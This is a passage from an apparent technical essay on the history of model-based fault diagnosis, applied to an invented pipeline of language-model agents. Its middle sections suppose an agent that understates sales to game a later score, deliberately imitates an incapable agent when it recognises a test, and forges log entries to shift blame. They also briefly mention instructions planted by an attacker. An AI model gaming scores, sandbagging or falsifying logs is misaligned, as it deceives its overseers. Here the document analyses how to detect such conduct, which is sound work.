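In GDE, as in Reiter's theory, a faulty component can do anything. De Kleer and Williams (1989), in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, point out that such a program treats a light bulb as equally likely to burn out or to become permanently lit, even when disconnected. Human troubleshooters, by contrast, use what they know about how things usually break.

The 1989 paper therefore gives every component a set of behavioural modes, which are named ways of working or failing. Each mode has a probability and usually a description of how the component behaves in that mode. A component is in exactly one mode at a time, so the probabilities of its modes add up to one. De Kleer and Williams called the extended program Sherlock.

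Their example is a row of three inverters with an input of 0. The output should be 1, but it is 0. Without fault modes, all three inverters are equally suspect. Now suppose that inverters nearly always fail by getting stuck at 1. The first and third should be producing a 1 anyway, so being stuck at 1 wouldn't change their outputs. The second should be producing a 0, and if it is stuck at 1, the third will turn that 1 into the incorrect final 0. So we can infer that the second is probably at fault without taking another measurement.

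Sherlock also gives each component an "unknown" mode, with a small probability and no description, because any list of faults may be incomplete. According to de Kleer and Williams, earlier programs that encountered an unlisted fault either made useless probes or gave up. The unknown mode makes no predictions, so no evidence can contradict it. It still becomes less probable when a known mode makes correct predictions, because Sherlock assigns each result a probability of less than one under the unknown mode.

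Struss and Dressler (1989), in "Physical Negation", made the opposite choice in a system called GDE+. They added a rule that a faulty component must be in one of its listed fault modes, so if the evidence rules out all of those, the component must be working. In a later handbook chapter, Struss illustrates this with a car whose headlights are on while its rear lights are dark and its starter does nothing. The obvious diagnosis is that the rear light and the starter are both broken. But a model of correct behaviour alone allows 21 other minimal diagnoses, including a dead battery together with a headlight that is broken but shining. Once the model includes rules such as "a broken light is never lit", only the obvious diagnosis remains.

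The drawback is that GDE+ can exclude the truth if the actual fault is not on its list. Adding an unknown mode prevents this, but then nobody can prove that a component is working, because it might always have a fault nobody has described. The same choice arises with agents. Suppose an investigator lists R's modes as normal, unable and misaligned, shows that R did not work normally, and then rules out inability. If the list is complete, R must be misaligned. But R might have obeyed instructions that an attacker planted in the ledger, or it might have learned the wrong goal without representing that anyone would object. Ruling out the other listed modes doesn't establish misalignment if the list is incomplete, so I would keep the unknown mode.

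Friedrich et al., in *Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault Models*, propose stating only what no component could do in any condition, instead of modelling faults. They show that, for an important class of logical theories, finding a first diagnosis this way takes polynomial time, whereas with fault models it can take exponential time. The approach suits agents quite well because nobody can list everything a misaligned K might do, but if K has no permission to write to R's file, K did not change the file, whatever its goals.

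### How modes change the diagnoses

When components have several possible modes, a diagnosis assigns a mode to every component instead of just listing the faulty ones. A conflict is a set of these assignments that cannot all be true together. Unlike Reiter's conflicts, it can include fault modes.

For example, suppose the investigator has opened R's file and found 40 and 50. Only {D} and {R} remain, with probabilities of 72% and 28%. Suppose also that D has two fault modes, "stale" with probability 0.045 and "unknown" with probability 0.005. A stale D returns a figure that the ledger used to hold. The ledger's history shows that the second figure was never 50. So D cannot be stale if R is normal, because a stale D would have returned some other number and a normal R would have copied it.

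If "stale" were D's only fault mode, this would prove that R failed. With the unknown mode, D may still have failed in some other way, perhaps by garbling its reply, so the probability that R failed rises only to about 80%. Either way, the investigator learns a lot about R from a record that does not mention it, because the "stale" mode leads to a specific prediction that could be false.

Nyberg's *A Generalization of the GDE Minimal Hitting-Set Algorithm to Handle Behavioral Modes* shows how to compute diagnoses from conflicts of this sort. In one example with two pressure sensors, the first cannot be fault-free if the second is fault-free or biased. So either the first sensor has some fault, or the second has a fault other than bias. The algorithm keeps a set of possible modes for each component and narrows the sets as conflicts arrive. This matters because the number of combinations grows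 quickly, from 32 for five components with two modes each to 1,024 with four modes each.

De Kleer and Williams write that minimal diagnoses become "virtually meaningless" once there are fault modes. One reason is that adding a fault to a valid diagnosis can now make it invalid. In Struss's car example, a broken rear light and starter explain all the evidence, but adding a broken headlight contradicts it. Another reason is that minimality compares only which components are faulty. "R is unable" and "R is misaligned" both have the faulty set {R}, so neither is smaller.

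Struss and Nyberg both describe a replacement, the preferred diagnosis. Someone ranks the modes of each component, with normal first and unknown last. A diagnosis is preferred if no other diagnosis consistent with the evidence ranks at least as well for every component and better for at least one. Ranking inability above misalignment, which seems natural because inability is more common and less alarming, would in practice stop anyone from ever diagnosing misalignment. An investigator would consider misalignment only after ruling out inability, and inability is compatible with almost any wrong answer. Sherlock's approach is better here because it checks the likelier modes first but still considers the others according to their probabilities.

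Sherlock also lets its user specify which modes don't need to be distinguished. If the company plans to replace R with another vendor's model whatever the explanation, the investigator can treat "unable" and "misaligned" as one outcome and stop once she knows that R was at fault. But if the company plans to keep R and give it better instructions, the difference matters a great deal.

### When no probe can help

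Suppose the investigator does need to know whether R was unable or misaligned. She splits R's failure rate of 0.02 into 0.015 for "unable" and 0.005 for "misaligned", so inability starts out three times as likely. These numbers are also invented, and they are harder to justify than the others because no manufacturer publishes a rate of misalignment.

The effect of a result v on the two explanations is given by Bayes' rule in its odds form:

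P(misaligned | v) / P(unable | v) = [P(misaligned) / P(unable)] × [P(v | misaligned) / P(v | unable)]

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the result if R is misaligned divided by its probability if R is unable. Suppose that in the models, an unable R saves 40 and 50 because it reads the wrong column, and a misaligned R saves the same values to keep the total low. Then every downstream probe has the same result in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 each time and the odds stay at three to one for inability, however many of these probes she makes.

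Querying D can still help to show whether R was at fault. But if the query rules out a fault in D, the probabilities of R's two fault modes rise by the same factor.

More detailed modes would help a little. If "unable" means that R reads the neighbouring column, then 50 must appear in that column, and if it doesn't, that version of inability is wrong. Detailed modes work well for inverters, which have a short list of typical faults. "Misaligned" is much harder to describe in advance, because what a misaligned agent does depends on its goals and on what it can do without being caught. It may even choose errors that look like those of an unable agent.

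### Changing the situation

Struss observes that the only way to confirm one explanation is to refute its competitors, and that a test consists of doing something to the system and observing the response. So if two explanations predict the same behaviour in the present situation, the investigator can look for a situation in which their predictions differ. Sherlock already does this to a limited extent, since it can choose inputs from a supplied set as well as choosing where to measure. *A Model-Based Active Testing Approach to Sequential Diagnosis* (2014) goes further by computing new inputs during diagnosis, for systems in which no direct probes are available. A company whose agents run on another firm's model is in roughly this position.

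For the sales report, suppose that R also has a later task, which the company will score on growth over this quarter's reported total, so understating the figure now will improve R's later score. Suppose too that an unable R and a misaligned R each get the figures wrong in 60% of runs. The investigator then changes only the later scoring, basing it on a fixed target so that R gains nothing by understating. An unable R still makes errors in 60% of runs because the table is just as hard to read, while a misaligned R no longer has a reason to understate and makes errors in only 5%.

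She runs the changed task five times, and R is right every time. If the runs are independent, the probabilities of that result are:

- if R is unable, 0.40⁵ ≈ 0.010
- if R is misaligned, 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

The ratio is about 76 to 1 in favour of misalignment. Getting everything right counts against R because an agent that suddenly stops making mistakes when it no longer benefits from them was probably able to do the task all along.

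In GDE's terms, a single run in the original situation gives no information about which mode is present, because both modes have the same error rate there. The first run in the changed situation is expected to remove about 0.20 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty between them. Neither result of a single run can rule out either mode, so the test has to be repeated, unlike a circuit test. The conclusion is also quite sensitive to one or two errors. With one error in five runs, the ratio falls from 76 to about 2.7, and with two, the evidence favours inability by about 11 to 1.

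The odds that R is misaligned depend on the prior odds as well as the ratio of 76. With the prior odds of three to one for inability, the final odds are about 25 to 1 for misalignment. If inability had started out 100 times as likely as misalignment, it would still be slightly more likely after the five correct runs.

### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that R does not recognise the test. Suppose instead that a misaligned R has an even chance of recognising the series of runs as a test, and that if it does, it imitates an unable agent by making errors in 60% of them. Five correct runs would still favour misalignment over inability by about 38 to 1. But three errors in five runs would favour inability by only 2 to 1, compared with about 306 to 1 if R could not recognise the test. So I think a result that points to misalignment is more informative than one that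 points to inability, at least if a misaligned R can imitate an unable one but not the reverse.

A misaligned R that recognises a test might instead behave perfectly whether or not it gains from understating. Its record would then look like that of an agent that made one unlucky mistake. A one-off fault explains the five correct runs slightly better than misalignment does, because it predicts them with near certainty. The investigator therefore also needs runs of the original task. If R makes errors again when it gains from understating, a one-off fault no longer explains its record well. If it doesn't, the comparison between 60% and 5% was probably wrong.

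The five runs also have to be independent. Suppose the difficulty is a confusing table layout, and R either understands it in every run or in none. Five correct answers then contain no more information than one, and the ratio is about 2.4 to 1.

The change must affect only R's incentive. If the investigator also rewrites the instructions and in doing so makes the table clearer, an R that lacks the ability will do better too. If that R's error rate falls to 20%, five correct runs again favour misalignment by only about 2.4 to 1. Replacing the database connection for the test would be worse, because the correct runs might then show only that the old connection was broken.

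Finally, the investigator has to guess R's motive. If R understated sales for a reason unrelated to its later score, removing the scoring incentive will not change its behaviour, and R will look incapable when it is actually misaligned. The test can provide strong evidence for a particular motive, but it cannot show that R has no motive. Researchers have since run tests of this kind on real models, where the error rates have to be measured.

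### The cost of looking

Choosing a series of probes, each based on earlier results, is now called sequential diagnosis. Ideally, the investigator would have a plan that specified the next measurement for every possible result. *Sequential Diagnosis by Abstraction* (2014) notes that computing the best such plan is intractable in general, which is why GDE and most later systems look only one step ahead.

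Looking one step ahead with entropy does not always work well. *Evaluating Active Learning Heuristics for Sequential Diagnosis* (2018) compared many ways of scoring probes and found that a poor choice can add more than 250% to the effort of a diagnosis. No score was best in every scenario. Entropy, though popular, did well in only one set of scenarios and was not the best even there. The results depended heavily on how uneven and how accurate the fault probabilities were. Fault probabilities for agents are mostly guesses, so it would be sensible to repeat the calculation with other plausible rates before running a demanding probe. In the sales report, D is still the best thing to query even if its failure rate is the same as R's, provided the fault persists.

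Computation can also be a constraint, because the program has to update its diagnoses after each measurement. Rodler (2023) tested this in *Memory-Limited Model-Based Diagnosis* on 12 real faulty knowledge bases, measuring until only one minimal diagnosis was left. In several cases, Reiter's tree ran out of memory at 32 gigabytes, while Rodler's alternative, which discards parts of the search and regenerates them when needed, used very little memory.

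GDE also assumes that all measurements cost the same. Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin (2017), in *A Generally Applicable, Highly Scalable Measurement Computation and Optimization Approach*, choose probes by both their cost and the number of further probes they are likely to require. In the sales pipeline, reading R's file costs almost nothing, whereas the five test runs use staff time and computing, so it makes sense to read the file first even though it yields less information. There is a 6% chance that the file will contain the right figures. If it does, {D} and {R} are no longer minimal diagnoses, and the investigator can check A's total next.

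Struss notes that some inputs could damage or destroy a system while certain faults remain possible, and suggests excluding them before choosing a test. With agents, rerunning a task may send a second email, place a second order or overwrite a file. If R may be misaligned, letting it act again with its full permissions is also risky. A copy of the pipeline with fake tools avoids these problems, but it makes it easier for R to recognise the test.

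A probe can also change what it measures, contrary to GDE's assumption. Querying D may make it refresh its cache and return the right answer, destroying the evidence of the wrong one. If R keeps a memory between runs, it may infer from questions about the second sales figure that someone is investigating. The investigator should therefore copy the logs, R's file and the cache before querying or rerunning anything.

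## From 1995: faults that the log cannot reveal

The methods of the 1980s diagnose a system from a snapshot, and if one set of values does not identify the fault, the investigator takes another measurement. A pipeline that runs every morning produces a sequence of events, and the investigator usually arrives after they have happened, when she can no longer recover anything that nobody recorded.

Engineers ran into this problem in cars and buildings in the early 1990s. Ford wanted to diagnose faults while a car was running, and Johnson Controls wanted to find stuck valves and failed pumps in heating systems that had few sensors and hard-to-reach parts (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018, *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*). A group at the University of Michigan worked on the heating problem, and in 1995 Meera Sampath and colleagues published *Diagnosability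 of Discrete-Event Systems*. They asked, before anything had gone wrong, whether the available sensors would ever reveal a given fault.

### What it means for a fault to be diagnosable

The Michigan group models a system as a finite automaton, a set of states and the events that lead from one state to another. Some events leave a record and others, including faults, do not. A run is a sequence of events, and its log is what remains after deleting the unrecorded ones. In the group's heating system, for example, a valve could stick open or closed without any signal, and the only sensors measured flow and pump pressure.

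A fault f is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, once f has occurred and at least n more events have followed, every run with the same log also contains f. If P(s) is the log of run s, the condition is:

There is a number n such that, for every run s that contains f and every continuation t of at least n events, every run ω with P(ω) = P(st) also contains f.

This is a worst-case definition because the same n has to work for every run. A single faulty run that stays ambiguous forever makes the fault undiagnosable, even if the fault shows up in the log of every other run. A more extreme property, opacity, holds when there is no run in which the event can be proved from the log. Designers want opacity when the event is a secret. Opacity is also harder to check than diagnosability, which has a fast test (*Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems (2019)*).

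Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, restates these ideas in terms of knowledge, where an observer knows something if it is true in every run that fits the log. Bollig also proves that an observer can detect every fault from the log within D steps exactly when the observer can confirm from it, D steps late, that no fault had occurred. So if a company cannot rely on its log to reveal a bad database, it also cannot rely on the log to confirm that the database is good.

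### Pairing the system with its own copy

Sampath and colleagues tested for diagnosability by building a second automaton that tracks every state the system might be in, given the log so far. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the system. *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2001) presents a test that doesn't require it, and Yoo and Lafortune independently found a similar test. Both rely on the fact that a fault can go undiagnosed only if a run with the fault and a run without it can produce the same log, however long they continue.

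Cassez (2010), in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, gives a version with four steps:

1. Make a copy of the system that remembers whether the fault has occurred.
2. Make another copy and delete the fault from it.
3. Run the copies together. Each can make unrecorded moves by itself, but they must make every recorded move together, so their logs always match.
4. Search for a loop that the pair can repeat for ever after the fault, with the faulty copy moving each time round.

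The fault is undiagnosable exactly when such a loop exists, and the loop provides a concrete example of two different histories with the same log. The search covers pairs of states, so the work grows only with the square of the system's size. The test also shows that in a diagnosable system with |Q| states, an observer can detect every fault within 2|Q|² steps, which is 32 steps for a system with four states.

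The definition assumes that runs never end, so Cassez adds a silent loop to any state where the system would stop. The loop adds nothing to the log, so if two explanations both match the log when a run finishes, they will always match it.

### The sales report, every morning

To apply the test to the invented sales pipeline, suppose that it runs every morning and that the ledger always lists 40 and 60. A, W and K work normally. Either D or R may develop a permanent fault, which turns the 60 into 50, and R has two fault modes, "unable" and "misaligned". The possible log fields then look like this:

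| Field | No fault | D faulty | R unable | R misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report and K's decision | 100, approved | 90, approved | 90, approved | 90, approved |
| R's saved file | 40, 60 | 40, 50 | 40, 50 | 40, 50 |
| D's raw reply | 40, 60 | 40, 50 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |

If the log contains only the report and K's decision, the first 90 shows that something has failed, but not whether D is to blame. In the paired test, one copy has a faulty D, and the other has a normal D and a faulty R. (The second copy can have other faults, as long as it doesn't have the one being tested.) Both copies produce an approved 90 every morning forever. Recording R's file as well doesn't help, because it contains 40 and 50 in both copies.

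Recording D's raw reply breaks the loop on the first bad morning. A reply of 40 and 50 means D failed, whereas a reply of 40 and 60 followed by a total of 90 means R did. But every run with a misaligned R still has a counterpart with an unable R and the same log, so misalignment here is opaque as well as undiagnosable.

### Choosing what to record

The company can use the paired test to calculate which log fields it needs. It adds a field, repeats the test and checks which loops have disappeared. It makes sense to start with every field the company could record because, as *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers (2010)* points out, if observing everything is not enough, no selection will be. If it is enough, the company can look for ways to record less. For a permanent fault in D, it could record the raw reply only every tenth morning and still detect the fault within ten mornings.

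All three fields together cannot distinguish R's fault modes, so the company needs a new kind of field or must observe R in a different situation. R's written reasoning is the obvious field to add, but it helps only if a misaligned R would write something different from what an unable R writes.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give some evidence about which log fields matter for language-model agents. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For each step, they recorded the agent's full input, its output, and the arguments, results and status of any tool calls. They also kept the task instructions, the agents' configuration and the system's design. A language-model agent then tried to find the step at which failure became inevitable. It was right in 30% of cases with the full record, 23% without the task and system information, 19% without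 the agents' inputs, and 17% without either.

These figures measure how well a particular investigator uses a log, not whether the log contains the answer. More direct evidence on that point comes from the same paper, in which Chen and colleagues reviewed 184 failures from an earlier benchmark that had kept only the agents' outputs. They judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from those outputs. Inputs are so useful because they can show which agent was at fault. In the sales pipeline, R's input is D's raw reply, the field that distinguishes a faulty D from a faulty R.

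### Missing entries

Even a well-chosen log may lose entries, but a loss does less damage if it leaves a visible gap. In one of Bollig's examples, a fault produces a blank step in a log that otherwise repeats the same symbol, and an observer who counts steps notices it immediately. If the log left out the blank step, the observer would lose this evidence of the fault. Numbering events before they reach the log is an easy precaution.

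The effect of these losses depends on what one can assume about them. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors (2022)* includes the case where a channel never loses more than k observations in a row. If k is three for D's raw replies, a permanent fault in D appears in the log by the fourth bad morning. Without a limit, the paired test finds a loop in which the recorder loses every reply forever. *Fault Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems under Non-Deterministic Observations with Output Fairness (2022)* argues that the test is then too strict for a recorder that fails only occasionally, since the loop requires it to fail permanently. The paper assumes instead that every possible observation eventually occurs, so one of D's bad replies will reach the log, but there is no guarantee of when.

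Sometimes the entire log is missing, for instance when the report survives only as text pasted into an email. For such cases, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes slightly biasing each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor with the keys can later work out which agent wrote which stretch of text. The agents have to cooperate at the time of writing, and the method recovers authorship, not the events behind the text. In a longer sales report it could show that W wrote the paragraph containing the 90, but D's reply and R's file would still be missing.

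### Delayed effects

A stale cache does no harm until the ledger changes. If D stops refreshing in March and the ledger next changes in June, the log until then is the same as if D had kept refreshing.

Bollig gives an abstract example in which a faulty system can produce normal output for an arbitrarily long but finite time before emitting a signal that reveals the fault. The observer always detects the fault eventually, but no deadline holds for every run, so the 1995 definition counts it as undiagnosable. This cannot happen in an ordinary finite automaton, because if detection could take arbitrarily long, some loop would let the fault stay hidden forever. It can happen when the model also requires an event to occur but sets no time limit, as in "the ledger will change eventually".

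Cassez shows how to compute the longest possible delay for a diagnosable fault, which helps the company decide how long to keep its logs. If a fault can take 60 days to appear and the company deletes raw replies after 30, the investigator may learn that D failed but have no record of the day the fault began.

### Faults that come and go

Under the 1995 definition, once a fault has occurred, it counts as having occurred from then on. A log that proves D timed out once in March satisfies the definition, but it does not show whether D was also failing on the June morning when the report was wrong. Lafortune and colleagues describe later work on intermittent faults, where each occurrence would ideally be detected before the fault is repaired. This is hard to do from a log when a database connection recovers within a second.

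The investigator now has to identify when components were faulty as well as which ones, and this greatly increases the number of explanations. The original evidence, one wrong total and one approval, left four minimal diagnoses: {D}, {R}, {A, K} and {W, K}. Suppose the same thing happens on two mornings. If the faults are permanent and were present on the first morning, there are still four minimal diagnoses, because each explains both reports. If components can fail and recover overnight, any of the four can explain each morning, which makes 16 combinations. Ten such mornings give more than a million. Most of these are far-fetched, but setting them aside requires estimating how often each component fails and how long its faults last.

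### A log that may be wrong

In the cases so far, every log entry has been true. Sampath and colleagues had already allowed for faulty sensors by including sensor failures among the unrecorded events.

Such failures are hard to spot when a broken recorder produces an ordinary-looking record. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studied rain gauges at automated weather stations. A gauge blocked by dust reports zero rain, which is also the most common correct reading in most places. Comparing each gauge with its neighbours worked well for isolated blockages but less well when a whole cluster failed together, as can happen in a dust storm. Two new methods that combined statistics with Reiter's consistency-based diagnosis did better on clusters. Software that writes "no error" by default resembles a blocked gauge, and a second record offers little protection if it comes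 through the same faulty code.

To allow for this in Reiter's framework, we add the logger as another component, L, with the rule that if L is normal, its entry matches the reply that D gave R. The investigator then observes only the entry, not the reply.

Suppose that R's file contains 40 and 50, while the log entry for D's reply reads 40 and 60. If she trusts the log, R must be at fault. With L in the model, there are two minimal conflicts:

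- **{L, R}.** If L is normal, D returned 40 and 60, and a normal R would have saved those figures.
- **{D, R}.** If D is normal, it returned the ledger's 40 and 60, and again a normal R would have saved them.

The minimal diagnoses are therefore {R} and {D, L}. Either R changed the figure, or D returned a wrong figure and L mistakenly recorded the right one.

If D, R and L fail independently, with the earlier invented rates of 5% for D and 2% for R and a rate of 1% for L, {R} is about 38 times as likely as {D, L}. But suppose that L queries D again a moment later instead of copying the reply R received. A stale cache may have refreshed by then, so L tends to record the right figures when D has served R the wrong ones. If this happens in half of D's failures, {D, L} becomes slightly more likely than {R}.

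The log is less trustworthy if R writes it. A misaligned R that invented the 50 can also record that D returned it, and D will then appear to be at fault. Chen and colleagues collected their traces with a separate layer of software that intercepts the agents' requests and the replies. This is safer, provided that the agents don't have permission to alter the stored traces.

If someone may have tampered with the log, the investigator needs a limit on how much that person could have changed. *Error- and Tamper-Tolerant State Estimation for Discrete Event Systems under Cost Constraints* (Li, Hadjicostis and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can delete, insert or replace entries up to a fixed number or total cost. It shows how to find the true sequences that could have led to the log, and how to test whether a fault remains diagnosable despite the changes. For example, three bad replies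 from D prove that D failed at least once if the attacker could have altered at most two entries, but not if the attacker had unlimited write access and could have forged all three.

### Agents without a small model

The paired test needs an automaton small enough to search, and nobody has one for a language-model agent. The agent's next action can depend on all the text it receives as input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so a waiting limit of 2|Q|² steps is too long to be useful.

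The test can still show that a log is inadequate. An engineer needs only one plausible pair of runs with different causes and the same log, which she can often construct by hand, as in the sales example. Showing that a log is adequate is much harder, because she has to cover everything the agents might do. A rough model is enough if it includes all the real behaviour, because if no two runs in the model can be confused, no two real runs can be either. But a model that broad will probably let a normal agent produce almost any output, and then nearly every faulty run will have the same log as some normal run.

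Probabilities help with this. Lafortune and colleagues trace the probabilistic versions of diagnosability to work by Thorsley and Teneketzis in 2005. Suppose an unable R overstates the total as often as it understates it, while a misaligned R always understates it. Ten understated totals in a row could still come from an unable R, so they do not meet the 1995 definition. Yet if the errors are independent, the ten totals favour misalignment by 1,024 to 1. To use this method, the company would have to measure the error rates, and measure them again whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

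### Checking and diagnosing during a run

Runtime verification avoids some of the modelling by checking only the run in progress against a set of rules. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (Hipler, Leucker and Rodler, 2026) combines it with Reiter's kind of diagnosis. The user describes the system's normal behaviour in Lola, a language for rules about values that change over time. At each step the program adds the latest observations and computes the minimal diagnoses. An observation may be an exact value, a range or unknown. The user decides how many past steps a diagnosis must explain, and whether components can fail and recover within those steps.

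Their example of an alarm system for a medicine cooling room shows why the window matters. No readings arrive at the last of three steps. A diagnosis of that step alone finds no faulty component, because no reading contradicts the assumption that everything works. A diagnosis over all three steps still includes the faults that the earlier readings revealed. So a diagnosis that finds no faults may mean only that recent evidence is missing.

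This would suit the more predictable parts of the sales pipeline quite well. The company could write rules for D, L and the arithmetic, treat D's reply as unknown on mornings when it was missing from the log, and start a diagnosis only when the reported total did not match the ledger.

But Hipler and colleagues tested their program only on two Boolean circuits, with six and 14 components, and broke one component at a time. In the larger circuit, whose output depends on earlier inputs, the program was guaranteed to find the fault only if the window reached back to when the fault began. On the smaller circuit, looking back 31 steps took less than a second per step when components stayed either normal or faulty throughout, but looking back 12 steps took up to 136 seconds when components could fail and recover. Agent runs can have more than 100 steps, so an investigator would have to group steps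 together or accept a short window.

The program also has rules only for normal behaviour, and Hipler and colleagues leave descriptions of particular faults to future work. So at best it could narrow the sales failure down to R on a certain morning, but it could not show whether R was incapable or misaligned.

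## 2003 to 2023: diagnosing teams of agents

From 2003, researchers applied model-based diagnosis, the family of methods that began with Reiter, to teams of robots and software agents. Unlike a circuit component, which only turns inputs into outputs, an agent chooses its actions using a plan and its beliefs about the world, so an investigator can ask what it believed as well as what it did. *Model-Based Diagnosis of Multi-Agent Systems* (Kalech and Natan, 2022) surveys twenty years of this work and divides it into the diagnosis of coordination faults and of faults in plans.

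### Agents that disagree

A coordination fault occurs when agents take incompatible actions, even though each may be following its own rules. Meir Kalech and Gal Kaminka of Bar-Ilan University began to study such faults in *On the Design of Social Diagnosis Algorithms for Multi-Agent Teams* (2003). Reiter's method is hard to apply to these faults because it requires knowing each component's inputs. An agent's inputs include messages, and if a broken radio misses a message, the investigator may not know that anyone sent it.

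*Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures* (Kalech and Kaminka, 2005) avoids this problem by defining constraints between agents' actions. A concurrence constraint requires two agents to take a particular pair of actions at the same time or not at all, while a mutual exclusion constraint forbids them to take a particular pair at the same time. If two agents break a constraint, at least one of them is abnormal.

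The example team has two scout robots and a paramedic robot. Each scout searches for a wounded person until its camera detects one or it receives a radio message that the other scout has found one, and then it waits. Both scouts must be searching or both must be waiting, and the paramedic must be on its way to join them when, and only when, they are waiting.

Suppose scout 1 finds the person, sends a message and waits. The paramedic sets off, but scout 2 does not receive the message and keeps searching. Its rules require this because it has neither seen the person nor been told that they were found. The investigator sees only the three actions. Scout 2's action is incompatible with scout 1's and with the paramedic's, so the conflicts are {scout 1, scout 2} and {scout 2, paramedic}. The minimal diagnoses are {scout 2} and {scout 1, paramedic}. The second would mean that scout 1 stopped too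 early and the paramedic set off without a reason.

If the investigator accepts the diagnosis {scout 2}, she can work back through that scout's rules to the radio. But Kalech and Kaminka treat a message lost in transit as a fault in the receiver, which classifies an environment failure as an agent's fault. To distinguish the two, she would have to model the radio channel as a component, as we did with the database connection in the sales pipeline.

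The smallest diagnosis can also be impossible to act on. In an example with six agents, it consists of agents 1 and 2, but no change to their actions would restore coordination. Kalech and Kaminka therefore define a stricter kind of diagnosis, in which the abnormal agents must have alternative actions that satisfy every constraint. In the example, only two diagnoses meet this definition, each with three agents.

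Constraints like these would be useful in the sales pipeline because checking them does not require access to the ledger. If R must save net sales exactly when W uses the heading "net sales", then net figures under the heading "gross sales" show that R and W conflict. The minimal diagnoses are {R} and {W}, although the real problem may be a vague request.

Later work diagnoses failures as differences in belief between agents. *On the Design of Coordination Diagnosis Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents* (Kalech and Kaminka, 2007) describes four robots carrying a table, one of which suddenly puts it down. That robot may believe they have arrived while the others believe they haven't. In a more detailed example, simulated helicopter pilots share rules about when to fly in formation and when to land and wait. An attacker lands while a scout keeps flying. The investigator works back through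 the rules and infers that the attacker believes they have reached the waypoint and the scout believes they have not.

This diagnosis does not show which pilot is right. It also depends on the pilots sharing a goal. Kalech and Kaminka build on theories of teamwork that define a team by its agreement on a joint plan or goal, and they trace disagreements to sensors, communication or the interpretation of readings. An attacker that landed to avoid the enemy might know that it had not reached the waypoint. The method can't diagnose that case because it defines a diagnosis as a set of conflicting beliefs. More generally, inferring a belief from an action requires assuming a goal, which an investigator who suspects misalignment can't do.

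### Which step failed, and why

A team can also fail while carrying out a plan that everyone agreed on. *Diagnosis of Single and Multi-Agent Plans*, by Witteveen, Roos and colleagues, treats the plan as the system to diagnose. Each step is a component, and two steps are connected when one changes something that the other needs. A later paper, *Primary and secondary diagnosis of multi-agent plan execution* (de Jonge, Roos and Witteveen, 2008), distinguishes primary diagnosis, which identifies the steps that went wrong, from secondary diagnosis, which identifies the underlying causes.

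Their main example is a suitcase that does not arrive in Amsterdam. The plan has eight steps, from labelling the suitcase to taking it to the arrival belt, and a failure in any of them would explain its absence. Other passengers' luggage from the same flight went through the same steps from the sorting area onwards, so if it has arrived, only labelling, transport to sorting, and sorting remain as possible causes. If the help desk then finds the suitcase in Amman, whose airport code (AMM) is similar to Amsterdam's (AMS), a sorting error becomes a good primary diagnosis.

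There are several possible reasons for the sorting error, and de Jonge and colleagues divide such causes into three types. They correspond fairly well to the explanations for a failed pipeline:

| Secondary diagnosis | Lost suitcase | Sales pipeline | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The sorter's sensor reads S as M | D returns an out-of-date figure | Environment failure |
| Environment | The label is damaged | The request is vague | Environment failure |
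| Agent | The check-in agent makes a mistake with the label | R saves a wrong figure | Incapacity or misalignment |

A secondary diagnosis often leads to predictions about other steps. A sensor that reads S as M should also send luggage for HVS to HVM, whereas a damaged label affects only one suitcase. The investigator can tell these causes apart by checking other luggage. In the sales pipeline, she could check whether other agents that use D also received old figures.

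The correspondence does not hold in the last row. De Jonge and colleagues say that an agent may fail because of incorrect beliefs or intentions, and that their model could represent these as further modes of the agent. This is very close to the distinction between incapacity and misalignment. But they add that faulty beliefs generally can't be specified in advance because they depend on the context, and in the suitcase example the agents' only fault mode is "abnormal". The model includes goals only to work out which ones the agents can still achieve after a failure, not as possible faults in themselves.

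One could add modes for R such as "believes guessing is allowed" and "knows guessing is forbidden". As before, the investigator could not tell them apart if both led R to save 50.

The method also requires the plan the agents actually carried out. If bad weather diverts the aeroplane, de Jonge and colleagues treat this as a change of plan, which their method cannot diagnose. This seriously limits the method for language-model agents, which often revise their plans as they go.

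Like Reiter's fixed list of components, plans also leave out many possible causes in the environment. A plan for a delivery truck may not mention floods, so a diagnosis based only on that plan can't identify a flood as the cause. *Multi-Agent Planning and Diagnosis with Commonsense Reasoning* (Son, Yeoh and colleagues, 2023) adds facts and rules that the planner took for granted, such as the rule that a flood at one end of a road blocks the road.

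Son and colleagues also distinguish failed actions from faulty ones. An action fails if its preconditions do not hold or its expected effects do not appear, but it is faulty only if the effects do not appear even though the preconditions hold. If D times out, R's step of copying the second figure fails but is not faulty, which correctly directs attention to D. But the distinction has the same gap as a contract that assumes a working environment, because it also counts R as not faulty when R invents a figure.

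### Comparing many runs

All these methods need a model of correct behaviour. Spectrum-based fault localisation, which comes from software testing, instead compares successful and failed runs to see which components are associated with failure. The spectrum is a table of the components that took part in each run. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2023), in *Distributed Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, give this example:

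| Run | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | took part | took part | – | failed |
| 2 | – | took part | took part | failed |
| 3 | took part | – | – | failed |
| 4 | took part | – | took part | succeeded |

A formula then turns each column into a suspicion score. One of the most widely studied, according to *FDG* (2021), a paper on how much each test case helps to locate a fault, is the Ochiai score:

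S = n₁₁ / √((n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₁ + n₁₀))

Here n₁₁ is the number of failed runs in which the component took part, n₀₁ the number of failed runs in which it did not, and n₁₀ the number of successful runs in which it did. The score is 1 for a component that took part in every failed run and no successful one, and 0 for a component that took part only in successful runs.

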